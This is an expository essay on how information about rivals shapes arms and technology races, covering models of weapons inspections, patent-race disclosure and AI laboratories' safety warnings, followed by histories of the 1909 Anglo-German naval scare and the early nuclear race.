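Racers usually decide what their rivals may learn. Coe and Vaynman traced Iraq's obstruction of inspectors to the danger inspections posed to the regime, but Saddam Hussein also wanted his enemies to stay unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, recount that he told his inner circle that it had none, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt. He thought proof would embolden his enemies to attack.

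### Deterrence by doubt

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a big power decides whether to attack a small one that may have built advanced weapons. The big power may be a dove, which does not want to attack; a hawk, which attacks even an armed state; or an opportunist, which attacks only if the small power is probably unarmed. Inspectors could determine with certainty, and at little cost, whether the small power has the weapons.

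An unarmed state has an obvious reason to keep inspectors out. For an armed state, letting them in should deter opportunists, but it could also lead the big power to attack. A few small powers might share their weapons with terrorists, and these have the most to gain from being left alone, so the big power may conclude that a state displaying its weapons is one of them. In one equilibrium, armed and unarmed states therefore both refuse inspections, and a refusal reveals nothing. In another, armed states always let inspectors in, so a refusal shows that a state is unarmed.

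For an example, let half of all possible big powers be doves and about 10 percent hawks, and let a weapons programme succeed 80 percent of the time. With a moderately expensive programme, the two equilibria compare as follows:

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| The small power tries to build weapons | 100% | 38% |
| It succeeds | 80% | 31% |
| The big power attacks | 18% | 40% |
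| An opportunist attacks and finds the small power armed | 0% | 9% |

Under disclosure, every small power tries to arm because opportunists would attack it if it were unarmed. Under ambiguity, doubt about whether it is armed gives it some protection, so it often doesn't buy weapons. Every type of big power prefers ambiguity in this example because it faces far fewer weapons. But attacks are more than twice as likely as under disclosure, and some are mistakes that an inspection would have prevented.

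If weapons are very expensive, the small power would not build them even if it had to accept inspections, so ambiguity does not benefit the big power. If they are cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has. Ambiguity is better for every type of big power only when the cost is in between, and that range can be narrow. In the example, this would no longer hold if the programme cost an eighth more or 4 percent less.

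The big power can also say whether it wants inspections. In one equilibrium, only opportunists demand them, because only they would act on the result. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, hoping the small power will not arm. That message reassures the small power only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, are more favourable to inspections. In their model, the powerful state can also pay the weaker one to disarm, and it is more willing to pay if it can verify the disarmament. They found that ambiguity is best for both sides only under limited conditions, and that inspections usually make peace without new weapons more likely. They point out that 190 countries have joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires inspections, and that only India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea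 remain outside it. However, many of the 190 may never have wanted nuclear weapons, in which case they gave up little by accepting inspections.

### News of a breakthrough

A racer that has made progress may want its rival to know. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. The harder a firm works, the sooner it can expect a breakthrough, but each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. If everyone can see each firm's progress, one set of numbers (a prize of 1, effort *e* costing *e*²/2 a year, and a discount rate of 10 percent) gives these levels of effort:

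| | Rival still needs two breakthroughs | Rival needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Firm needs two | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Firm needs one | 0.47 | 0.70 |

When a rival makes its first breakthrough, a firm that has not made one works 29 percent less, while a firm that has made one works 48 percent harder.

Now suppose that progress is private, but a firm can prove a breakthrough without giving away the technology, for instance by releasing a video of a working prototype. The firm wants to discourage a rival that is behind, but it cannot tell whether its rival is behind. If the rival has also succeeded, or soon does, the news will spur it on, and it will keep its own success secret from then on. In Kocourek's numerical results, firms reveal a breakthrough at once if research is hard, because the rival will probably stay behind for a long time. If research is easy, they never reveal it. If the difficulty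 is intermediate, each firm would like the other to reveal first.

Disclosure can discourage a rival enough to make it quit. Gill (2008), in *Strategic disclosure of intermediate research results*, found that a leader may publish results to show that it is committed to a project, even though the rival can learn from them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* cites two more recent models. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealing progress discourages a rival from continuing. In the model by Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026), a milestone also encourages rivals by showing that the problem can be solved, and firms disclose when the discouraging effect is stronger.

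Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, examine a race in which the first step may be impossible. Both firms become more pessimistic the longer they go without a success, and eventually they quit. A firm that succeeds early announces it to claim the credit, although its rival can then use the solution too. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet and hopes its rival will soon give up. *Strategic R and D success announcements* (1995) has a similar result. Late in such a race, a rival's silence is therefore only weak evidence that it has failed.

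News of a breakthrough can also change how a firm works. In Kim and Poggi (2025), *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, firms can develop a product with an old technology or look for a better one first. Suppose developing the product takes an average of 2.5 years with the old technology, while finding the better one takes an average of one year and developing the product with it takes another. Both firms start by looking. If one learns that its rival has found the better technology, it has a 25 percent chance of winning if it keeps looking and a 29 percent chance if it switches to the old technology, so it switches.

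Kim and Poggi found that firms hide their breakthroughs when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that secretly used a technology before a rival patented it. Very large stakes can therefore lead firms to keep a discovery secret even when sharing it would speed up the work.

### Warnings that hint at progress

A laboratory that discovers a danger in its own technology may want to warn people, but a rival can learn from the warning how advanced the laboratory is. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Haotian Ding gives the example of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

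In the model, a laboratory sometimes finds firm evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can take precautions. A rival then either keeps its planned pace or speeds up its research.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those without it. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. It loses 3 in either case, and another 3 if the hazard is real. After a warning, speeding up is therefore worthwhile only if the rival is at least 60 percent sure that the laboratory is advanced.

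If every laboratory had to publish its evidence, the rival would be 70 percent sure and would always speed up. But publication is voluntary, and advanced laboratories withhold their findings more often because they lose 3 when a rival speeds up, while other laboratories lose only 1. Suppose publishing is worth 4 to a laboratory, mostly because of an outside reward, and preparing the report means a loss of anything from 0 to 12.

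- If the rival always sped up, only 44 percent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would not pay.
- If it never sped up, 70 percent would come from advanced laboratories, so speeding up would pay.

In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 60.61 percent of warnings. Advanced laboratories publish 18 percent of their findings and others publish 28 percent, so exactly 60 percent of warnings come from advanced laboratories. At that share, the rival gains nothing by changing its behaviour.

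The next table shows what happens as the reward changes. Without any warnings, the risk of an accident would be 3.6 percent.

| Reward for reporting | Chance that the rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 37.5% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 60.61% | −0.024 |
| 4.2 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |
| 3.25, with a confidential channel | 8.33% | −0.159 |

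If a laboratory is not rewarded for publishing a warning, its only reason to publish is that an accident would hurt it too. Publishing costs money and may shrink its lead, so it publishes only if it expects the warning to lower the risk. Both sides face the same accident, so a warning that lowers the laboratory's risk also lowers the rival's. This reasoning fails if the warning protects the laboratory's own users but the rival's haste endangers other people.

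A modest reward leads laboratories to publish useful warnings they would otherwise withhold. But if the reward is large enough, a laboratory will publish even when the rival's response adds more risk than the defenders remove. A regulator might not notice the problem, because the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60 percent as the reward rises from zero to 4.2, while the rival speeds up more often.

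Now suppose that laboratories can also report to defenders confidentially. Ding assumes that a confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it is worth 3.75 to a laboratory instead of 4. An advanced laboratory that goes public gains the extra 0.25 but loses 3 if the rival speeds up. It will go public only if the chance of the rival speeding up is no more than 0.25/3, or 8.33 percent. If the chance were any higher, all the advanced laboratories would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. The confidential option therefore lowers the chance from 60.61 to 8.33 percent.

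Both kinds of laboratory also report more often, and about a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. Together, these changes make the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. The result depends on the rival not learning of the confidential reports.

Ding chose the numbers for illustration and left out two things that could change how a rival responds. Public warnings may include direct evidence of capability, as Anthropic's did when it published benchmark results. A laboratory's lead could also be too large to overcome, in which case news of its progress would discourage the rival, as in the patent races.

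### Learning that the technology is dangerous

In Ding's model, proof of the hazard slows the rival if the rival's beliefs about the laboratory's progress stay the same. Accurate information about hazards might therefore dampen a race if it could spread without revealing who is ahead. The size of this effect depends on what each racer stands to lose.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that people can race even when going fast is not in their own interest. She imagines cities hurrying to haul wooden horses through their gates before their enemies get one. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't tell which from the fact that others are hauling horses. A city that learned its horse was full of soldiers would have a selfish reason to stop.

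A city in this story can protect itself by leaving its horse outside, but an AI disaster could also harm those who had held back, so a racer has to consider what its rivals will do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which two states might build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Each state either races or pauses. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. In the version below, a state gets 1 if it wins safely, gets 0 if its rival wins safely, and loses *C* if there is a disaster. These payoffs correspond to full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, except that a rival's victory there was as bad as a disaster, while here a disaster can be much worse.

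The chance of winning depends on performance as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with a decisiveness of 10. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then show how large *C* must be for a selfish state to pause:

| | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two level states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A state with a lead of 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| A state that is 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose two evenly matched states both believe that *C* is 1, so both race. If they learn that *C* is really 1.5, they keep racing. If it is 5, they are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if it expects the other to. If it is 10, both pause whatever they expect. If one state is ahead and *C* is 3, the leader pauses but the laggard races.

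News that a disaster is more likely than states thought can have the same effect. If racing carried a 30 percent risk of disaster for the same gain in speed, the thresholds for two states that are level in the race would fall from 1.6 to 0.3 and from 8.9 to 3.1.

In this model, pausing means taking full precautions and developing more slowly, so a state that pauses can still win. A real moratorium would stop development, so the model probably understates how much a state would lose by adopting one. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't measure how much a government would give up to avoid a disaster.

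The model assumes that both states know *C*. If only state A learns that *C* is 5, state B still thinks *C* is 1 and races regardless. A knows this, so it races too. If only A learns that *C* is 10, A pauses, but B still races and wins 82 percent of the time. The risk of disaster falls only from 15 to 12 percent, whereas it would fall to zero if both knew.

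## The Anglo-German naval race and the dreadnought scare of 1909

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War was based largely on accurate public information. Germany built its fleet under a series of navy laws, beginning in 1898, which set how many ships it would have and when it would start building them. The second law, in 1900, doubled the planned number of battleships to 38, and an amendment in 1906 raised the number of large cruisers from 14 to 20. After another amendment in 1908, Germany was to start three battleships and one large cruiser every year up to 1911, the British navy minister told Parliament (Hansard, 7 July 1909).

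Anyone in London could read Germany's naval laws to see what it planned to build, but could learn much less from them about what the ships were for. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, introduced his programme in stages and stayed vague about its ultimate goals.

In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much stronger than its predecessors that politicians in both countries began to count ships of the new type separately. Britain had about fifty older battleships fit to fight, but they would be worth less each year, and its lead in dreadnoughts was small. (Here, as in the debates of the time, "dreadnoughts" include the large, fast cruisers later called battlecruisers.)

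Britain tried restraint first. The previous government had planned to start four dreadnoughts a year, but the Liberals, who took office at the end of 1905, started three, three and two, partly to encourage other countries to limit their arms. The navy minister, Reginald McKenna, said in Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* that Germany started one, five and five in the same years. Restraint can signal good intentions, as in Kydd's spiral model, but McKenna said that Britain was far enough ahead to hold back without any ultimate risk. Even a greedy state might have done the same, so Germany could learn little about Britain's intentions from its restraint.

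German officials had also told the British that Germany's programme depended only on its own needs, and that Germany would build the same number of ships whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none.

### Early orders and new workshops

In March 1908 Herbert Asquith, soon to be prime minister, reassured the House of Commons that Germany might fall behind its published naval programme and would certainly not exceed it. He added that Britain could build a dreadnought in 24 months while Germany needed 30, so Britain could wait to see what Germany started and still finish first. By the end of the year the Admiralty, which ran the British navy, believed neither claim.

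*Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (Seligmann, 2010) shows from archival records that the Admiralty's doubts about the speed of German shipbuilding had been growing for some time. Heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls, so Germany's output of dreadnoughts depended on the Krupp works at Essen. Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, visited the works in 1907 and found two workshops under construction, each with 22,000 square metres of floor. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to start eight or nine battleships a year, whereas two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's own maximum at six.

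The best-known warning about Krupp came from H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, who wrote to the government in May 1906 that Krupp was expanding enormously and later told his story to the newspapers. His firm stood to profit if ministers believed him, and a senior officer noted that confirmation from "an unprejudiced source" was desirable. The Admiralty already knew about the expansion, probably because Krupp had invited Dumas's predecessor to look round.

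None of this caused a crisis while Germany kept to its timetable. Then, in October 1908, the *Berliner Tageblatt* newspaper reported that Germany had already ordered two battleships that it was not due to order until April 1909. The new attaché, Captain Heath, confirmed the story and learned that material was piling up in the yards. The Admiralty sought corroboration from Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms manufacturer Vickers. When the Schichau yard in Danzig refused to let him in, Dawson walked out onto the ice in front of it. He saw that a small cruiser had left its slip early and that work had begun there on the keel of a large battleship.

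By then the Sea Lords, the naval officers on the Admiralty's board, had threatened to resign together unless the government responded.

### Thirteen, seventeen, twenty-one or twenty-five

McKenna put the case to Parliament on 16 March 1909, in a debate printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909). He asked for four dreadnoughts that year, and for power to order guns, armour and other parts for four more in case Germany built faster still. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, thought this utterly insufficient. The two sides gave these figures for the spring of 1912, when the ships under discussion would be ready:

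| Forecast for spring 1912 | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|
| The government's "certainty" | 13 |
| The government's "possibility" | 17 |
| Balfour, if Germany started eight ships in 1909, as he believed it had in 1908 | 21 |
| Balfour, if Germany also started four more on 1 April 1910 | 25 |
| Number that Germany actually had | 10 |

The last figure comes from Seligmann, who adds that Germany did not reach 21 until after the war began. Britain expected to have 16 by the same date, or 20 with the extra four.

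The Spectator (1909) found the government's calculations "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to go into them. But most of the disagreement was about just two things, when Germany started its ships and how long it took to build them:

| German ships | Ready if building takes 24 months | Ready if building takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 programme, started early in November 1908 | November 1910 | November 1911 |
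| 1909–10 programme, started in April 1909 | April 1911 | April 1912 |
| 1910–11 programme, started in April 1910 | April 1912 | April 1913 |

Balfour assumed that both countries built ships in 24 months and that Germany had started all four ships of its 1909–10 programme in November, so he warned that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts to Britain's 10 by December 1910. McKenna thought the thirteenth German ship would not be ready until August 1911. Both were too pessimistic. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, so the ships of the 1910–11 programme could not have been ready by the spring of 1912, and Germany could not have had the forecast 17 dreadnoughts by then. A one-year error in the building time put a whole year's programme of four ships into the forecast too soon.

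### Right about the orders, wrong about the pace

At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that two yards had been promised contracts in the autumn of 1908. He said he had done this to get a better price. He added that any yard that started early to avoid dismissing workers had made that decision itself, and that the navy still expected the ships 36 months after April 1909. The two ships were part of the regular programme rather than additions to it, as McKenna confirmed in Hansard for 21 April 1909. Neither entered service early.

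The Admiralty was right that Germany had placed orders in advance and that Krupp had become far more productive, but wrong about how fast Germany could finish a ship. Seligmann thinks this was probably because British officers had seen excellent yards and workshops but knew little about what delayed their work. The German navy kept changing its designs and was slow to inspect parts. Nearly all its armour came from a single combine, Krupp-Dillinger, which had no competitors and often delivered late.

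The Admiralty was also wrong about why the orders were early, although it had heard the right explanation before the scare began. Dumas later recalled telling his superiors in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships early to keep the yards busy during a slump. Such recollections can be self-serving, but a letter from the same month supports his. In it Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy, told McKenna of a report that Germany would start an extra dreadnought because its yards were short of work. Krupp's new workshops also had an innocent explanation. McKenna told Parliament on 29 March 1909 (Hansard) that Germany needed a large expansion just to carry out the programme it had published in 1908.

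Several historians have treated the scare as a panic. David Lloyd George, then in charge of the Treasury, had dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and A. J. A. Morris wrote in *The Scaremongers* (1984) that the fear rested on "assumption and suspicion". Others suspect that the Admiralty exaggerated the threat to get more money. There was certainly an organised campaign for a bigger navy, which senior officers, journalists and politicians promoted together between 1884 and 1914 (Cesario 2016). The opposition's supporters used the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and arms firms stood to gain from a bigger navy. A 1912 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, criticises the private profits made from "imaginative journalism and false information".

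Seligmann argues that the fear was sincere and rested on sound intelligence. McKenna had come to the Admiralty as a strict economiser, and he risked his career by asking for more ships. One of the Sea Lords gave the same forecast of 17 or 21 German dreadnoughts in a private letter to a fellow officer, whom he had no reason to mislead. As late as 1913, an internal Admiralty handbook still listed the two early contracts as fact.

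This evidence rules out the idea that the Admiralty made up the early orders, but it does not show that the Admiralty judged them well. Dawson's employer would profit from a naval build-up just as Mulliner's would, yet the Admiralty trusted Dawson and not Mulliner. Seligmann himself finds that the Admiralty consistently put the worst interpretation on the news from Germany, though he thinks it probably did so out of prudence.

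The published timetable may have made that interpretation more tempting. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of it, so when the British found that he had, they stopped trusting the completion dates he gave them. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" Fisher wrote. If Germany had published no timetable, it would have had none to break, and the two early contracts would have meant much less.

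### Assurances and the second four ships

Germany gave Britain a largely accurate account of its plans while the British government was still deciding. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, relayed it to the Commons on 29 March 1909, in the debate printed in Hansard as *Vote of Censure*. Germany had said that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. It had also said that the two ships with early contracts would be ready for trials in April 1912 at the earliest, and that it would not invite tenders for the other two ships in that year's programme until late summer.

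Grey accepted all this "in all good faith", and said if the Admiralty had made a mistake, it had overestimated German progress. But he pointed out that the declaration did not bind Germany. It also did not cover gun mountings, so Germany could stockpile them without breaking its word and then finish ships quickly if it changed its mind. An opposition speaker, Arthur Lee, said a declaration of intention could be obsolete within a week, while a battleship took two years to build. Grey added that a lack of information could be a reason to build, because when in doubt, the government would always put national safety first.

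On 26 July McKenna announced that Britain would order the second four ships. According to Hansard for 3 August 1909, the government said, when asked, that it still accepted the German declaration and had received no news of a change in Germany's intentions before the announcement. In March, Asquith had described the extra ships as a precaution in case Germany accelerated further. McKenna now argued mainly that Italy and Austria had each announced four dreadnoughts, and that Germany had started eleven in three years to Britain's eight. He still cited the early German contract, which he said could only be explained by a wish to finish the ship as soon as possible.

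The government therefore ordered the ships even though it believed the assurance that should have made them less urgent. The navy's annual cost rose from £35.1 million in the 1909 estimates to the £40.6 million recorded in Hansard for 14 March 1910.

### Exchanging facts

Grey had proposed that the two navies exchange information directly through their attachés, including the progress of ships under construction, so that each could say it knew the facts instead of relying on diplomatic assurances. At the time, a statement by the German naval office reached the Admiralty through the German foreign office, the German ambassador and Grey himself. He also suggested that the navies could compare their spending plans before the start of each year, to see whether a cut by one would allow a cut by the other.

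*Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) says that Captain Hugh Watson, who became attaché in Berlin in August 1910, raised the idea of such an exchange with every senior official he met. In December the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, called for an open exchange of views to remove distrust. According to the Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911), McKenna announced the following April that both governments had accepted the exchange in principle.

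They had not settled some important details. In Hansard for 20 April 1911, a member of Parliament asked whether the exchange would take place before or after the government presented its annual naval plans. The timing mattered because facts exchanged afterwards could no longer change the plans and could only help to quiet rumours about them. The minister could not answer. In Hansard for 1 April 1912, another member asked about a similar distinction, between ships under construction and ships merely projected. Three years after Grey's proposal, Winston Churchill, who had replaced McKenna, would say only that negotiations were in progress.

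One obstacle was that exchanging information could clear up suspicions about the pace of building but not the disagreement over fleet sizes. Grey had said in 1909 that any arms limit would have to leave Britain with the stronger navy, and that a German government would find this hard to defend to its public. By 1911 the German chancellor openly opposed limiting armaments, even as his government agreed in principle to share information about them.

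### The Haldane mission and the naval holiday

In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to look for a settlement. He met the chancellor, the Kaiser and Tirpitz. Britain wanted Germany to cut its naval programme substantially, and Germany wanted a British promise to stay neutral in a future European war. Each side understood the other's demand well enough, and neither would meet it. In March the British cabinet proposed wording on neutrality, which Bethmann Hollweg called "worthless to our purpose".

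During the visit, the Germans gave Haldane a copy of their next navy law before it was published. Grey had asked for this kind of openness, and the information was accurate. But the law would expand the German fleet much more than the British had expected, and it shocked the Admiralty. The British learned from it that the two sides were further apart than they had thought.

In 1912 and again in 1913, Churchill publicly proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start any large warships. Some historians have doubted that anyone but Churchill took the idea seriously. The International Churchill Society quotes the German ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, who told Berlin that Churchill meant it and thought it workable. Germany's leaders were still against it, as were the British opposition, much of the press and the officials who made foreign policy. Lichnowsky's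 accurate report made no difference, because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead.

### Why Germany slowed down

The race slackened around 1912 without an agreement, partly because Germany's published naval law provided for starting four large ships a year only until 1911. Grey had told the Commons in 1909 that German dreadnought output would drop once that period ended. The law of 1912 added to the programme, but Germany did not go back to four a year.

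The other reasons were mostly domestic. The encyclopedia article *Haldane Mission* notes that supporters of the German army had begun to demand a larger share of the budget. Germany could raise less than Britain in taxes and loans, and the Social Democrats, who opposed military spending, had become the largest party in parliament.

Information about Britain may have contributed. In October 1911 Vice Admiral Eduard von Capelle, one of Tirpitz's closest colleagues, expected British resolve to give way. He argued in *The Goals of the German Battle Fleet* (Capelle, 1911) that Britain could not afford to build two ships for every German one, and that if it ruled out both war and an arms race, it would have to come to an agreement. The eight dreadnoughts Britain ordered in 1909 were good evidence against this, since they showed how much it would pay to stay ahead. But Capelle wrote two years after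 that order, and the new navy law came later still, so German leaders either did not take in this evidence or were not persuaded by it. Money seems to have restrained them more than the evidence did.

### If they had known

If the Admiralty had known in March 1909 that German yards needed at least 36 months to build a dreadnought, the forecast of 17 German ships would have been dropped, as would Balfour's forecasts of 21 and 25. The first four new ships would have given Britain 16 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 against Germany's ten, so the German fleet would have been a poor reason to rush an order for four more.

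Knowing how fast Germany was building would probably have delayed British orders more than it reduced them. Germany's law provided for a fleet that Grey put at 33 dreadnoughts, and Britain intended to outnumber it whenever it was complete. Delay would still have spread the cost, let Britain's designers respond to new kinds of German ship, and perhaps spared both countries some of the hostility that the scare aroused. Grey told the Commons that people returning from Germany reported fears there that Britain was preparing to attack, which he called "a most wild apprehension".

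The information could have had this effect only if Britain had been able to check it. Berlin had already supplied a fairly accurate figure, and Grey believed it, but the government still had to allow for a change of plan that it might discover too late. Regular visits to the yards and gun shops would have helped Britain detect such a change sooner. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models, quick detection would have made restraint easier. Britain could have kept its four extra ships in reserve if it had been sure of noticing a German stockpile of gun mountings in time to match it.

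Accurate knowledge of German intentions might have had the opposite effect. Germany had no plan to overtake Britain by 1912, and the British government largely accepted this. In the longer term, however, Capelle and his colleagues wanted a fleet strong enough to force Britain into an agreement on German terms. Grey had said that a superior German navy would put Britain's existence at stake, because Germany also had a far larger army. If the British government had been able to read Capelle's paper in 1911, it would have had more reason to keep building.

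## Intelligence and the nuclear and missile races

Before 1914, Britain could read Germany's naval programme in a published law. The nuclear rivals published no such plans, and for much of the 1940s and 1950s each had to guess what the other was building. Governments acted on some false reports, such as the American forecasts of hundreds of Soviet missiles, and some true ones, such as the detection of the first Soviet atomic test. Both kinds sometimes sped up the race, and true reports that might have slowed it tended to arrive late.

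### The race against a German bomb

Scientists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German government began a secret uranium programme the following April, according to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*. Albert Einstein was therefore right to worry in August 1939, when he signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb.

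By mid-1941, researchers in the German programme doubted that any nuclear weapon was feasible, and they made little progress after 1942. One cause was that the physicist Walter Bothe had wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for reactors. Scientists in the United States had better results, but Leo Szilard had persuaded them to keep such work secret, so the Germans could not discover the error by reading journals.

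The Allies knew that Germany had uranium and wanted heavy water from Norway, but otherwise had only rumours. Meanwhile, they were learning that a bomb was practical. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ran from one pound to 44 tons. In July 1941, a committee of British physicists reported that about 25 pounds would be enough. In *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian says that this report persuaded Churchill to build a bomb, and that Roosevelt heard about it that October and told his scientists to go ahead. The Allies had accurate information about the technology but almost none about Germany's progress, so they assumed the worst about it.

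The Americans learned the truth about Germany's bomb program in November 1944, when an intelligence team called Alsos captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how quickly the news changed minds. The team's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one before the war ended. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, said that the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, could take another couple of years to win the war if he needed them. In December, the spy Moe Berg took a pistol to a Zurich lecture by Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist. Berg had orders to kill Heisenberg if Germany seemed close to a bomb, but decided that it was not.

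In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a racer that discovers it has a large lead takes more care. The Americans now knew they had such a lead, but they carried on at full speed and tested their bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Goudsmit had expected to be home by about Christmas, but his team instead received more staff and a new task, to keep the Soviets from getting German uranium and scientists.

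The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project on Christmas Eve 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the time the Americans learned that Germany was not a serious competitor, the project had acquired other purposes that the news did not affect.

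Einstein later regretted his letter. Lipscombe (2019), in *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb*, quotes him telling *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would never have lifted a finger." Emery-Xu and colleagues place a version of this remark in a letter to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died two years before the *Newsweek* interview. Nobody could have known in 1939 that the Germans would fail, when their programme was only a few months old. Knowing it would have been most useful to the Americans in 1942, before they built their enormous factories. Even then, they would have had to trust that Germany would not try again.

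### What Soviet spies supplied

The British report of July 1941 also reached Moscow, through a spy, that October, but the Soviet government did not act on it at first. German troops were approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after hearing that the Germans were also working on a bomb.

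Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In the summer of 1945 other agents reported that the Americans would test it in July. Yet Holloway estimates that early that year the Soviet bomb project employed at most about a thousand people. Stalin made the project his highest priority only on 20 August, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. By 1951 it employed more than 600,000.

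Several years of accurate secret reports had less effect on the size of the Soviet atomic effort than the bombing of Hiroshima, partly because the war with Germany was over by then and Stalin could spare the resources. The bombing also showed how destructive the weapon was and that the Americans would use it. According to three Soviet officials who were at the Potsdam conference in July, Stalin already expected the Americans to use the bomb to shape the peace.

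The stolen designs saved the Soviets time. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that his team copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved a year or two, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov reject the claim that spies rather than physicists made the bomb. Spying can have saved time without making this claim true, since Soviet physicists had to be good enough to use the stolen designs.

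In the models of technology races, a racer learns through espionage how far ahead its rival is. Fuchs also told the Soviets how to catch up, and that kind of information narrows the gap as well as revealing it.

Telling Stalin about the bomb openly might have had a different effect. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the Americans to do so before using it, as a basis for controlling it together. Holloway once shared Bohr's hopes, but came to think that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless. He still told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that a frank statement at Potsdam would have been better than President Truman's vague hint. It would have shown Stalin that the Americans were willing to discuss the weapon, while telling him almost nothing new about it.

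### A true report and the hydrogen bomb

American experts generally thought that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1953. Houghton finds that this belief rested largely on speculation and left American leaders in no hurry to improve their intelligence. On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft collected radioactive air east of the Kamchatka peninsula. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, a panel of scientists concluded that the Soviets had set off an atomic explosion in late August.

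The Soviet government had kept the test quiet. Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that it might have stayed secret if the Americans had not set up their detection system in time. The news strengthened the case in Washington for a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. A committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed developing it. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb replied that the Soviets had built an atomic bomb sooner than anyone expected and might already be ahead on the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue.

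The report was true, but it showed only that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The Americans had no information about Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb until the Soviets tested one in August 1953, so the claim that they might be ahead was a guess. The guess had some basis, though. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons scientist who later studied the archives, concluded that in 1950 the two countries had equally good ideas for a hydrogen bomb. In 1951 the Americans found the design that worked, and the Soviets found theirs in early 1954.

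This episode fits the prediction that racers speed up when they learn that a gap is small. Until September 1949 the Americans thought they were about four years ahead. They had less reason to wait once they knew their lead was smaller than that.

Fuchs's confession pushed them further. He confessed a few days before Truman's order, which Holloway thinks was too late to affect it. But six weeks later Truman ordered an all-out effort, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) states that the Fuchs case definitely influenced this second order. Supporters of the bomb argued that Fuchs might have given the Soviets a head start.

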